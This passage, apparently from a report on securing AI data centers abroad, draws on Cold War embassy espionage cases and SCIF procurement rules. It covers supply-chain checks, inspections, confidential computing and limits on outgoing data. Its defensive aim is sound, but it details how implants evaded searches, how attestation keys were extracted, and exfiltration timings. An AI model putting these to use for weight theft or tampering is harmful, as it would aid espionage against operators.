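The Marine guard case in Moscow is better known, and early accounts made it sound worse than it was. After Clayton Lonetree's confession in December 1986, investigators suspected that Marines had let Soviet agents into the old embassy at night. In April 1987, while the investigation was still open, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a worst case in which agents had repeatedly spent hours in the most sensitive rooms. The Marine Corps later dropped all charges against Corporal Arnold Bracy, Lonetree's supposed accomplice, and the allegation that Lonetree had let agents in. In August 1987, a court-martial convicted Lonetree of espionage for what he had given the KGB.

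The committee's criticism of the embassy does not depend on the nighttime visits. The alarms relied on a single Marine at the main guard post, so recruiting very few people could have exposed the whole building. The committee recommended tours of no more than six to nine months and lie-detector tests for departing guards. Short tours are hard to staff when cleared people are scarce. A three-year project that needs 480 watchers at a time would have to fill 1,920 postings if each tour lasted nine months.

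Everyone knew that locally hired staff at the US embassy in Moscow might report to the KGB. An FBI expert told the committee in 1985 that the embassy employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs, while Soviet missions in the United States used only their own people. Ambassador Hartman preferred known informers, but depending on local staff also gave the Soviet government leverage. In October 1986 it withdrew them all during a dispute over expelled diplomats. A data center with only local technicians would be open to the same pressure, and its machines need daily attention.

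Embassy practice suggests two changes for a data center's core zone, neither of which is a published proposal. The owner should keep a few independent watchers there even if every builder has a clearance, although US rules would allow their removal. The owner should also make sure that no one person can open a door, silence its alarm and erase the record. That would make a lone insider like Underwood much less useful to a buyer.

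## Buying, shipping and storing materials and equipment

Even an electrician with a Top Secret clearance can unknowingly install an implant if it is already inside the part. US rules for overseas SCIFs therefore cover each item from purchase to installation. The fullest public version of these rules is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2020 specifications.

### One breaker panel, from supplier to wall

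When a SCIF at an embassy needs a circuit breaker panel, the project's security staff first decide whether the panel is inspectable, meaning that approved methods can check it for implants on site. This depends partly on the site's equipment, so a panel that one embassy can X-ray is non-inspectable at another that has no suitable machine.

The specifications include a checklist that runs from sand to telephone systems. For each item, the project team marks whether it is inspectable and picks a method, such as X-rays, ultrasound, a metal detector or breaking a sample open. The notes on the form give an idea of the work involved:

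- Pour sand, cement and gravel through a mesh, and occasionally check them with a magnet.
- Test at least 10 percent of the reinforcing bars for internal voids with ultrasound.
- Break open a random 3 percent of interior stonework.
- Unpack bundles of tiles and examine no more than two tiles at a time.
- Take apart any furniture with built-in lamps or electrical devices.

The test for voids should reveal a hollow reinforcing bar with a device inside. It would probably miss a solid bar altered to serve as an antenna, as happened in Moscow, so someone also needs to compare the delivered steel with the drawings. For precast concrete made off site, the checklist requires either secure shipment from the United States or a construction surveillance technician present at the casting.

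The specifications bar purchases from any country that the State Department rates a critical threat for technical spying or includes in its Prohibited Countries Matrix, even if the item can be inspected. Otherwise, an embassy may buy inspectable goods in the United States, the host country or a third country, and inspect them on arrival. For a SCIF outside an ambassador's authority, the accrediting official must approve buying these goods abroad in advance.

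A non-inspectable panel should come from a US supplier by secure transport. In exceptional cases, embassy staff may buy one locally, under conditions that make the purchase hard to predict:

1. They choose at random among the available suppliers, typically three or more.
2. They give the supplier no notice and do not reveal that the panel is for a SCIF.
3. They take a panel that is already on the shelf, because an order would give someone time to alter it.
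4. A cleared American takes it immediately and keeps control of it until it is in secure storage.

Buyers should also avoid returning to the same shop so often that an intelligence service notices. The specifications aren't quite consistent about this exception, since the checklist requires all non-inspectable items to come from the United States. The Department of State's *Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994) classifies as Confidential any message that links materials to a controlled access area. A purchase order that named the room would defeat the purpose of buying anonymously.

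For transport to count as secure, either an approved courier must stay with the shipment around the clock or the shipper must fit the container with devices that detect tampering. An escorted shipment is considered compromised once the courier loses physical custody or sight of it. An unescorted container is considered compromised if its devices show tampering or if it deviates unacceptably from the approved transit plan. A non-inspectable item must stay out of the SCIF even if compromise is only suspected. The Department of State's 1994 rules still allowed staff to use such an item in an ordinary part of the building, which made it easier to reject a doubtful shipment on a tight schedule.

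On arrival, the panel goes into a secure storage area, a locked, guarded space for approved materials, and stays there until the day crews need it. Cleared Americans control the area. Its walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb in above a false ceiling. A locked and alarmed shipping container inside a secure perimeter is also acceptable. In 1985, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff found that the Moscow embassy had left its improved alarm system in nonsecure space before installation. Anyone who got in could have studied or altered it.

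### What random selection can do

Builders can also take materials for a SCIF from the building's general stock. As each shipment arrives, cleared Americans pick items at random and move them to secure storage. They may take up to 25 percent of the stock in Category I and II countries and up to 35 percent in Category III. They may take more only if they can inspect each item.

The specifications do not explain the caps, but they may be meant to force an intelligence service to alter more sheets of plasterboard, which raises the risk of discovery. Suppose a service wants a 95 percent chance that at least one altered sheet from a large shipment ends up in the SCIF. If the SCIF takes every sheet, the service needs to alter only one. If the SCIF takes a random 35 percent, the service needs to alter 7, because 1 − 0.65^7 is about 95 percent. At 25 percent, it needs to alter 11, and about 8 of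 those would go into ordinary rooms, where a plumber might cut one open and find the alteration.

The caps therefore make an attack only slightly more expensive and slightly easier to discover. Buying from shelf stock is more effective when the SCIF needs only a few items. If three shops each have 200 suitable breaker panels and a buyer picks one at random, an intelligence service that has altered a single panel has a 1 in 600 chance of success. To have an even chance, it would have to alter 300 panels, and at least 299 of them would go to other customers.

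Random selection does not protect against large-scale tampering. If a share p of the stock is altered, the chance that n random items include at least one altered item is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table assumes the stock is much larger than the purchase.

| Share of stock altered | 100 random items | 10,000 random items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | About 10 percent | 99.995 percent |

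Even if only one item in a thousand contains an implant, a buyer of 10,000 items should expect about ten altered ones, while a buyer of 100 can hope to avoid them. Choosing items carefully does not help, because every item carries the same risk.

The same formula, however, helps the buyer look for mass tampering. If 1 percent of a large stock is altered and a laboratory can always recognize an altered item, testing 300 random items gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent is altered, the same chance requires testing about 3,000. Random testing is weak against a single altered item, but random selection protects well against that attack. An owner should use both, because an attacker must then alter enough items to reach the target but too few for the laboratory to notice.

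### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

In 1984, the National Security Agency discovered that the Soviets had been altering American office equipment on its way to the old Moscow embassy. The fullest public account is *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), by one of the agency's historians. The agency had learned in August 1983 that an ally had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. In February 1984, President Reagan approved a plan, named GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment in the Moscow embassy and examine the old machines in the United States.

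Buying the replacements was difficult. The embassy had no central inventory, and many machines did not match their diagrams. It needed 250 IBM Selectric typewriters, but IBM's factory had little stock left, so the agency could get only 50, which went to the most sensitive areas.

Before shipping the new equipment, the agency X-rayed and took apart every item, and it recorded any oddities so that it could recognize later changes. It then protected the shipment in layers:

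- A coating on components would reveal tampering.
- Technicians sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not replicate.
- Burlap around the crates marked them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. Even the staples had microscopic markings.
- Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

Two cleared couriers accompanied the equipment on a military flight to Frankfurt, where Americans guarded it in a warehouse. Lufthansa then flew it to Moscow in stages, although under today's specifications, foreign airlines are the last choice. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets shut off power to the embassy's elevator for maintenance, so staff carried most of the ten tons by hand. As far as the agency knows, nobody tampered with the equipment.

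About 25 people searched the old equipment at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. Many expected to find a bug in the encryption machines. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length and looked solid to the naked eye. Six of the 44 typewriters in the first lot had implants. Later searches found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16.

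A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball, which metal arms turn and tilt in a different combination for each character. The Soviets had fitted nonmagnetic arms with strong magnets in their tips, and sensors in the bar converted the magnets' movement into a four-bit code for each character. After every eight characters, the implant sent the codes by radio in a short burst. Each burst held only 32 bits, but eight bursts could carry a 256-bit key.

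The code was ambiguous, and the implant could not detect spaces or hyphens. The agency's analysts concluded that the Soviets had likely used probability to recover the text. Encryption did not protect the documents, because the implant captured each one as a secretary typed it.

The first altered typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976 and the last in January 1984. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs officials had the machines. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install one, so even a short customs delay would have been enough. There was no sign that any American had helped.

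American inspectors had nearly found the implants earlier. In 1978 they found an unexplained antenna in an embassy chimney, and a technician X-rayed parts of some typewriters. He checked only the motor and power components, which the battery-powered implants of that time left unchanged. The inspectors' radio equipment, some of it from the 1950s, was too slow to catch the implants' radio bursts. The implants also transmitted near television frequencies, and the Soviets could switch them off during a search.

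Nobody knows exactly what the Soviets learned from the typewriters. The FBI tried to establish where each machine had been and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed the records every two years. Maneki calls the operation a lucrative source for the Soviets, which seems a fair guess since it ran for about eight years, but there is no public list of compromised documents. A data center owner should keep the serial number, location and repair history of each machine for as long as the building operates, so that if an implant is found, the owner knows what data it could have reached.

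The Soviets were more careful with their own typewriters. They prohibited their staff from using electric ones for classified work and shipped manual ones for that work from Moscow in diplomatic pouches. Their embassies kept the manual typewriters in sealed containers when they weren't in use.

Congress responded with $35 million for embassy security. The State Department spent some of it on buying, storing, transporting and repairing office equipment more securely, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In 1988 the department also built a facility to inspect and package any equipment that handles unencrypted text before it goes to posts abroad.

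Tamper-resistant packaging also depends on people using it correctly. In 1984, a chemist from the National Security Agency visited the USS Mount Whitney to see how the crew stored its encryption keys. The man in charge told him the agency's plastic bags were great for fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, instead of only that day's key.

### The African Union headquarters

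Secure transport would not have protected the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, a more recent case, if the reports about it are true. China paid for the $200 million building, which opened in 2012. The Chinese company Huawei supplied most of the computer systems, also at the Chinese government's expense, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, until technicians noticed in January 2017. Le Monde also reported hidden microphones in desks and walls, according to the South China Morning Post.

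Le Monde based its spying report on anonymous sources inside the African Union. China's envoy called the report "preposterous and absurd," according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018), and the African Union dismissed it too. Huawei also denied involvement, according to EBSCO's *Huawei–African Union Controversy (2018)*. The African Union had a diplomatic reason to deny an embarrassing story about a major donor, but the allegation remains unproven.

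The Addis Ababa case is still useful for planning because the alleged attack needed no secret access to a shipment. A guarded route would have protected the typewriters, because someone altered them after they left a trustworthy factory. In Addis Ababa, one government paid for both the building and most of its computers. If that government wanted to spy, it could have tampered with the equipment before shipping it, and sealed crates would not have helped. The owner's best protections would have been using a different supplier and monitoring outgoing traffic, which is reportedly how the technicians noticed the transfers.

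### What a data center has to buy

A large data center buys some components by the hundred thousand, far more than the modest amount of equipment an embassy's secure rooms need. The table applies the embassy questions to the main types of equipment. Its judgments about inspection and precautions are inferences and don't come from a published proposal.

| Equipment | Can the site inspect it? | Main exposure to China | Most useful precaution |
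|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with AI chips | Boards by X-ray; chips themselves hardly at all | Minor parts and some boards; the advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan | Trusted assembly and sealed racks |
| Network switches | Partly, as with servers | Some parts and assembly | Verified firmware; strictest sourcing at network exits |
| Optical transceivers | A sample, in a laboratory | About two-thirds of world shipments | Non-Chinese parts at network exits |
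| Power converters | Casing and boards, but not every chip | Heavy reliance on imports in parts of the power system | Disconnected controls |
| Batteries | Control boards; cells only by destructive testing | Heavy reliance on imports | Disconnected controls and fire separation |
| Cooling controllers | Usually, because they are small and few | Varies by maker | Disconnected controls and manual override |

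China is almost certainly one of the barred countries, so applying the embassy ban to everything in a data center would be very disruptive. China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026) describes how the United States depends significantly on China for transformers, switchgear, batteries and optical technology. President Trump recently declared a national emergency over foreign equipment for the bulk power system and gave the Energy Department authority to regulate some purchases. The administration was also considering limits on foreign-made inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current.

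Optical transceivers are the best recent evidence of how hard a country ban would be. A transceiver turns electrical signals into light for a fiber-optic cable and back again, and a large AI cluster needs enormous numbers of them. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's transceivers in 2025 and took about 60 percent of the revenue from those used for data communications, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report that cites Counterpoint Research.

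In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese data center devices. The ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at US data centers, according to *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (China Economic Review, 2026). *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reported that earlier restrictions had covered Chinese drones, routers and humanoid robots, and that industry officials were anxious about how far this one would go. *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* (Li, 2026) warned that Western suppliers did not yet have the capacity to replace Chinese production of optical parts, so expensive AI chips could sit idle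 until the parts arrived.

The FCC left Chinese transceivers out of the equipment restrictions it finished tightening in September (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). The decision is evidence that they are hard to replace, but not that they are safe. FCC rules apply to equipment sold in or imported into the United States, so even a full ban would not have kept Chinese transceivers out of a data center in Abu Dhabi. An owner there would have to write restrictions into its purchase contracts.

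Those contracts need to define where a product comes from. The embassy rule bars procurement from certain countries, but its public text does not explain how to treat an American breaker panel with a Chinese circuit board inside. The FCC's new framework goes further and covers chips, modules, firmware, design ownership and place of production as well as brand and final assembly, according to *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) explains that the commission's list of restricted equipment now includes whole categories of foreign-made technology as well as named suppliers. Chinese transceiver makers also buy some of their most advanced optical components abroad, so a label naming one country describes very little of such a product.

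Zoning makes the transceiver problem easier to manage. A malicious transceiver inside an accelerator hall could corrupt or interrupt traffic, but it has little memory and its fiber leads only to another machine in the building. One at a network exit could more easily help data escape. The owner could require non-Chinese transceivers at the exits, where it needs relatively few and Western factories can probably already supply them. In the halls, it could use more than one maker so that a single supplier could not shut everything down. This purchasing approach is an inference from the embassy rules, not a published proposal.

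### Substitutes for inspecting every item

A company that needs thousands of servers cannot buy them at random from shops, but it can randomize where they go. If it orders the same model for data centers in Virginia, Finland and Abu Dhabi, it could send all the servers to its own guarded warehouse and choose the Abu Dhabi units at random. If Abu Dhabi takes a quarter of each batch, an attacker at the factory would again have to alter 11 servers for a 95 percent chance that at least one goes there. About eight of the 11 would go to the other sites, where technicians might find them. The method fails if Abu Dhabi needs a special model, so the company should avoid custom hardware where it can. Like the four measures below, this method is inferred from embassy practice and is not a published proposal.

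An owner can check a device's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, by reading it directly from the memory chip and comparing its digital fingerprint with the maker's approved version. Having the device report its own fingerprint is weaker, because altered firmware can report a false one, unless a separate security chip does the measuring. If the manufacturer is malicious, the approved version may itself be compromised. Neither firmware check would have caught the typewriter implants, which were extra hardware. To find added hardware, the owner also needs X-rays of a known clean unit to compare with later deliveries, as the National Security Agency had.

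**Trusted factories.** The embassy checklist treats specially fabricated metalwork as inspectable only if a construction surveillance technician is present while it is made. That rule is another reason to have staff supervise the building of server racks and power modules at the factory, where they can also sample and test parts before assembly. They cannot look inside every chip, so the owner still has to trust the chipmaker. Memory encryption can limit the data that a compromised component on the board can read, but not the data that a compromised processor can read.

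**Sealed racks.** A factory can assemble, test and seal a complete rack of servers, then ship it in a container that detects tampering. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts and weighs 1.4 tons, a 100-megawatt data center needs about 770 racks, ignoring the power for cooling. Together they would weigh about 1,080 tons, more than 100 times the weight of the GUNMAN shipment. At ten racks per container, they would fill 77 containers, which a competent shipping team could track and guard.

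Customs is the weak point, as it was for the typewriters. A commercial container has no burlap wrapping to exempt it from inspection. If officials open one without the owner's staff present, the owner should treat it as compromised. Sending back servers worth several million dollars would be painful, so the owner should decide beforehand what to do with them. Following the 1994 embassy rule, the owner could use them in a less sensitive place, such as a separate hall that never holds frontier model weights or the keys to them.

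Cooling controllers, battery monitors and power converters do not need a connection to the servers or the internet. The owner can put them on a separate network and send readings out through a link that physically can't carry data back in. An implant in a Chinese-made controller then couldn't receive commands through the network, but it might still have a hidden radio, or a timer set to shut down the pumps on a certain date. Staff therefore need to check the controllers for radios, keep manual controls, and avoid buying the main and backup systems from the same maker. The manufacturer also can't repair disconnected equipment remotely, so the site needs its own technicians.

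These precautions have to continue after the data center opens. Parts fail constantly in a large data center, and a replacement that arrives by ordinary courier gives an attacker the same opportunity as the typewriters did. The owner should buy a large stock of spares with the original equipment, keep them in secure storage and choose among them at random. When the stock runs low, the new order should follow the same route as the first one, even if a hall has to run at reduced capacity until the parts arrive.

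## Inspecting the finished building and working in one that cannot be trusted

Trusted workers and guarded shipments make implants less likely, but the owner still has to check the finished building. In a technical surveillance inspection, specialists listen for radio signals, scan the walls for metal and electronics, X-ray objects and take some apart. Each method detects only one property of an implant, so a search can prove that a building contains an implant but can't prove that it has none.

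### When US rules require a search

For SCIFs abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center bases the requirement on the threat category and the type of project:

- In Category I countries, specialists must search every newly built SCIF. They must also search after any renovation that costs at least half as much as replacing the SCIF.
- In Category II and III countries, the accrediting official decides whether those projects need a search.
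- In all three categories, specialists must search when a project turns uncontrolled space into a SCIF. At an embassy, they do this after construction ends.

If nobody does a technical search, security staff must carry out an ordinary physical inspection and choose countermeasures from what they see.

The specifications require "maximum demolition" of uncontrolled space, which is space that nobody has been protecting at the Secret level, before it can become part of a SCIF. The public text doesn't define "maximum demolition", but it presumably means stripping the room to its structure. Nobody knows who has worked in the room or what is behind its plaster, and removing the plaster is more reliable than searching through it. The builders can then put up new surfaces from controlled materials, so the final search covers walls whose history the owner knows. Space that has stayed under Secret-level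 control can be exempt from demolition if it meets other State Department conditions.

A company that leases a finished data center abroad takes over uncontrolled space. By analogy with the SCIF rules, before moving in it should strip the rooms it plans to use for key storage and control, and open up the cable routes everywhere else. This is an inference, not a published proposal.

### What earlier searches missed

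Several searches failed to find the listening device in the carved Great Seal at the US ambassador's Moscow residence. In the fall of 1951, a British officer's radio receiver picked up two British diplomats talking in another room of their embassy. An American officer had the same experience at the US embassy. Technicians investigated and found nothing, according to the US State Department. Soviet workers redecorated the ambassador's residence early the next year, and several inspections there found nothing either.

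Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, suspected that the Soviets removed their bugs before each inspection team arrived. In September 1952 he had his equipment shipped separately and stayed at the residence for three days as a house guest. While Ambassador George Kennan dictated an old unclassified dispatch, Bezjian scanned for radio signals, picked one up, and traced it to the carving.

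The beam-activated device inside was a cavity resonator, a small chamber that responded to voices and passed them on by radio. It needed no wires or electric current, and it contained no iron or steel that the metal detectors of the day could find. A second, larger cavity in the carving had once held an older, battery-powered bug. The Soviets had probably upgraded the device without anyone noticing.

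Bezjian succeeded largely because he hid his search and gave the eavesdroppers something to listen to. A data center owner could do the same by inspecting without notice while the machines run a realistic but worthless model. This is also an inference, not a published proposal.

Twelve years later, searchers at the Moscow embassy had much better information because Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector, had told US officials about bugs in particular offices. Two technicians then spent ten days demolishing a tenth-floor office, according to the State Department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, another chapter of its security history. They tore up the floor, removed the wiring and burned out a jackhammer on the plaster, but found nothing until they cut away the radiator and saw a hole about 3/16 of an inch wide. Behind it, a foot deep in the wall, was a microphone.

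They then checked behind other radiators and found dozens more. The chapter gives the total as 52 in its text and 64 in a photo caption. A news report from the time, which the Advanced Electronic Security Company reposted, put it at more than 40. The report added that Soviet workmen had apparently installed the microphones 11 years earlier and that many still worked.

The microphones in the Leningrad consulate were also still working when Americans removed them. Hyde credited them with "decades" of service, which may be too high because the consulate opened only in the early 1970s, but even 15 years would span several consuls. The earlier discovery of altered typewriters from the consulate apparently did not lead searchers to the microphones.

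Searchers can also find evidence without understanding it, as they did with the chimney antenna in Moscow. A State Department security engineer who took part in that 1978 inspection told The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that nobody understood the typewriter attack until 1984.

### Why finding bugs does not clear a building

Because of the discoveries in Moscow, technicians searched the new US embassy in Warsaw, which Polish workers had helped build. They found 37 microphones behind radiators. There were none behind the radiators in the deputy chief of mission's office, so they kept looking and found one behind the baseboard. It belonged to a separate network of 17. John Bagnal, one of the technicians, later speculated that the baseboard network was a decoy, meant to satisfy a searcher before he reached the radiators. Hyde also thought an eavesdropper might be wise to let searchers find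 a few devices. But two teams might instead have installed the networks at different times. Either way, a searcher who stopped after finding the first network would have missed the second.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as its methods. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an implant, and the team would find one 80 percent of the time. After a clean search, the chance is:

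0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = about 17 percent.

But if the implant is a new design that the team would find only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 47 percent. The owner would get the same clean report in both cases and might not know which case applied.

Sending in a second team helps inspectors estimate how many bugs remain. Suppose one team finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 25. But the method works only if the teams search independently. If both use the same equipment, both will miss any device it can't detect, such as one like the bug in the Great Seal, and the estimate won't include it.

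Even the KGB's own records could not establish that every bug in the new Moscow chancery had been found. In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, gave US ambassador Robert Strauss a thick file on the bugging and a case of the devices. Bakatin hoped the Americans would now finish the building and move in, and Strauss thought he was sincere. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Strauss replied that if he tried to use the building, people would believe the KGB had disclosed three-quarters of the bugs and held back the rest.

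American engineers could check every device in the file, but that would not show that the file was complete. Even if Bakatin was honest, his staff might have left things out. The file could still help searchers recognize similar devices elsewhere. A builder's list of the radios and spare cables in a data center could help inspectors in the same way, but checking the items on it would not show that nothing was missing.

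### A room within a room

An embassy that can't prove its whole building is clean can still make one small space that is easy to check. The State Department installed its first clear plastic conference room in Moscow in 1960. Diplomats called these rooms "bubbles." Engineers emptied an existing room of furniture and fixtures, searched it, and put up a plastic and aluminum room inside it. The early models measured 12 by 15 or 12 by 20 feet, with five inches between the inner and outer walls.

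The old news report describes a room whose walls, floor, ceiling and supports were transparent, so nobody could hide anything in it. The staff only had to inspect a few clear panels and keep sound from reaching microphones in the surrounding building, instead of finding every microphone. Moscow had three such rooms by 1963. After the discoveries of 1964, the State Department sped up their installation at all its major and sensitive posts.

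In 1969 a security officer monitoring radio signals at the US embassy in Bucharest overheard a classified meeting in one of these rooms. Someone had hidden a transmitter in the heel of the deputy chief of mission's shoe after he sent the pair out with his butler for modification. Security officers then covered the rooms with what the department's historian calls plastic wrap, to weaken such signals until they could make permanent changes. The wrap was presumably foil, since plastic does little to block radio waves.

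A data center could use a room like this for conversations about keys and for the few people who handle them. This is an inference from embassy practice, not a published proposal. The model itself would be much harder to protect this way because its machines fill a whole hall and need power, cooling and network connections.

### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

Confidential computing offers a model roughly what the plastic room offers a conversation. It promises safety inside a data center whose operator the developer doesn't fully trust. The protection combines encrypted weights with a check on the machine that will use them:

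1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them abroad. It keeps the key on a server that it controls, perhaps in the United States.
2. A machine in the foreign data center starts the developer's software in a protected part of memory. The processor encrypts what it writes there and keeps other software out, including the site's own operating system.
3. The processor signs a report on the software and the state of the machine. The signature depends on a secret inside the chip, and the chipmaker's certificate vouches for it.
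4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the software with the approved version. Engineers call this remote attestation. If everything matches, the server sends the key.
5. The protected software decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If the protection works, a stolen drive contains only encrypted data, and an administrator at the site cannot simply copy the weights from memory. Intel and AMD build these features into server processors, and Nvidia offers them for AI chips.

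| | Secure room in an embassy | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Conversations | Weights, keys and users' data |
| What the owner has to trust | The panels and the people inside | The chip, its maker's keys and the approved software |
| How the owner checks it | Looks through the panels | Reads a signed report |
| A known way in | A bug that someone carries inside | A device on the memory connection |

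The third row shows the biggest difference, because the developer can't see into a processor the way a diplomat can see through a plastic wall, and has to rely on the report. Attestation also establishes only which software is running, not whether it has flaws. Like the diplomat's shoe, an approved program with a hidden weakness passes the check and brings the problem inside.

### What researchers showed in 2025 and 2026

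Two attacks made public in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, broke this protection on current server processors. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted output until the key changes, so an attacker who can see or manipulate the memory traffic can work out secrets without the memory key.

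TEE.fail was more worrying for attestation. Its researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that processors use to sign their attestation reports. With those keys, they could forge a report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to a technical forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers also ran work on an AI chip, outside the protected area, and still passed Nvidia's check.

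That last result matters most for model weights. In an AI server, most of the weights are in memory packaged with the AI chip, where inserting a device is much harder. But if the developer's server accepts a forged report, it will send the key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker can copy the weights there.

Intel and AMD both exclude attacks of this kind from what their products are meant to defend against. AMD plans no firmware updates, and Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a software patch. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted these attacks because it varied the encryption every time it wrote data. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

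In May 2026 researchers showed that some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how they used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD's system for vouching for those processors depends on that secret. Milan is an older generation, and the result doesn't show that newer chips have the same flaw. A developer can refuse to send keys to a chip model that has been broken, but only if it knows about the break.

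These were researchers' demonstrations, not thefts from a working AI data center, but they still limit what confidential computing can replace. It remains useful against remote hackers and curious administrators but is much weaker against a technician who can open a server. That technician is the person a developer should worry about most at a site someone else built and operates.

Sakurai's remedy is to prove who manages each machine. The organization that runs a data center signs a certificate for each processor's unique identification number, and the developer checks it along with the usual report. The check took about five milliseconds in tests, and Intel has proposed a similar certificate for its own chips. Checking the certificate stops an attacker from taking a server home, breaking its security and passing it off as one in a guarded building. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers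 who can reach the organization's own machines, whether through poor management or an altered supply chain, so the developer still depends on the organization's guards.

### Limits on outgoing data

A second barrier is a limit on how much data can leave the building. AI developers already use such limits, and Anthropic announced some in 2025 to help protect its model weights. They suit a site that only answers users' queries, since it has to receive new models but never needs to send one out.

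Suppose such a site sends out a million tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each, or 4 megabytes a second. A thief who could use the whole connection would need 500,000 seconds, or about six days, to send out the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example. But the site's own traffic needs most of that capacity. The table shows how long the theft would take using only the spare capacity.

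| Spare capacity above normal traffic | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 days |
| 10 percent | 58 days |
| 1 percent | 579 days |

Developers replace their best models within months, so a thief who needs 579 days will end up with an old one. The equipment that enforces the limit should be physically unable to exceed it, because an intruder could change a software setting. The equipment should also be in the core zone.

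A critic could reply that a limit on the volume of outgoing data doesn't stop someone from sending out small secrets such as keys, or from carrying out a drive in a pocket. Storing the weights at 4 bits per parameter would also cut the time needed to steal them from 579 days to 145, and a thief could disguise stolen data as ordinary answers to users.

These are good reasons not to rely on the limit alone, and to keep the long-term keys outside the country. But the limit forces a thief to take more time or involve more people, which gives the owner more chances to notice the theft.

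A limit on outgoing volume works less well for other kinds of site. A data center that produces video sends out far more data, so a stolen model would be easier to hide in the traffic. One that shares training work with other sites may routinely have to send out whole sets of weights. The owner could restrict those transfers to fixed addresses over a separate encrypted line, but a volume limit would no longer distinguish theft from normal traffic.

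### Repairs, replacements and visitors

Spies can also install implants after a building opens. In April 1956, technicians at the US embassy in Prague found a partly installed network of microphones with wires leading to the attic. The installers had apparently come in through a false brick door in a wall shared with another building. Renovations give them another opportunity. When workers renovated the top floors of the Moscow chancery in 1953, the embassy posted no night watch. Ambassador Charles Bohlen attributed this to carelessness and a wish to save money.

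Visitors alone can be enough to compromise a finished building. In 1999 the FBI caught a Russian diplomat operating a bug in a conference room at the State Department's headquarters in Washington. The bug ran on low-power batteries, which made it hard to detect but meant someone had to switch it on from outside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug*. Security staff had to sweep the entire building to find it. The year before, the department had ordered escorts for all visitors, then dropped the rule after six days because senior officials complained. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-565*, the resulting poor control of visitors made it difficult to work out who had planted the bug, or when.

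A data center needs far more repairs than a conference room. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example has about 770 racks. If each rack has 72 AI chips and 5 percent of the chips fail each year, technicians have to replace about 2,800 a year, or seven or eight a day. The failure rate is only illustrative, but any realistic rate gives technicians a reason to open servers constantly. A 15-minute attack could easily fit into one of those visits.

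Sakurai's certificates could help control this, because an organization can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. The owner could do so whenever anyone opens a server, so that the machine receives no keys until a second person has compared its insides with photographs of a clean one. Technicians could also swap out the whole faulty unit and repair it in a separate room, which would keep outside specialists out of the hall. If a specialist has to work in the hall, the escort should record what he touched. These procedures are inferences from the SCIF rules and Sakurai's design, not published proposals.

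Someone who buys a retired server has unlimited time to extract its signing key, so Sakurai requires the organization to revoke the certificate of any machine it sells or retires. The organization should also destroy the machine's storage drives.

The threat can change too. If the State Department raises a post's threat rating for technical spying, the agency that uses a SCIF there has to check the SCIF against the stricter requirements. A data center owner would need a similar review if, for example, the host government changed or a Chinese company took over the building next door.

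The building is opened up most when the owner replaces the AI chips, perhaps every four years. In the example, spreading the work evenly would bring in more than 190 new racks a year and crews to install them. AI servers usually cost more than the building around them, so a full replacement would easily pass the 50 percent threshold that triggers a new search of a SCIF in a Category I country. Applying that rule here would be sensible, although this too is an inference and not a published proposal. The owner should replace the hardware one hall at a time and search each hall while it is empty, because the floor, cable trays and cooling pipes will not be as easy to reach again for years.

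## Cost, delay and the choice of what to build abroad

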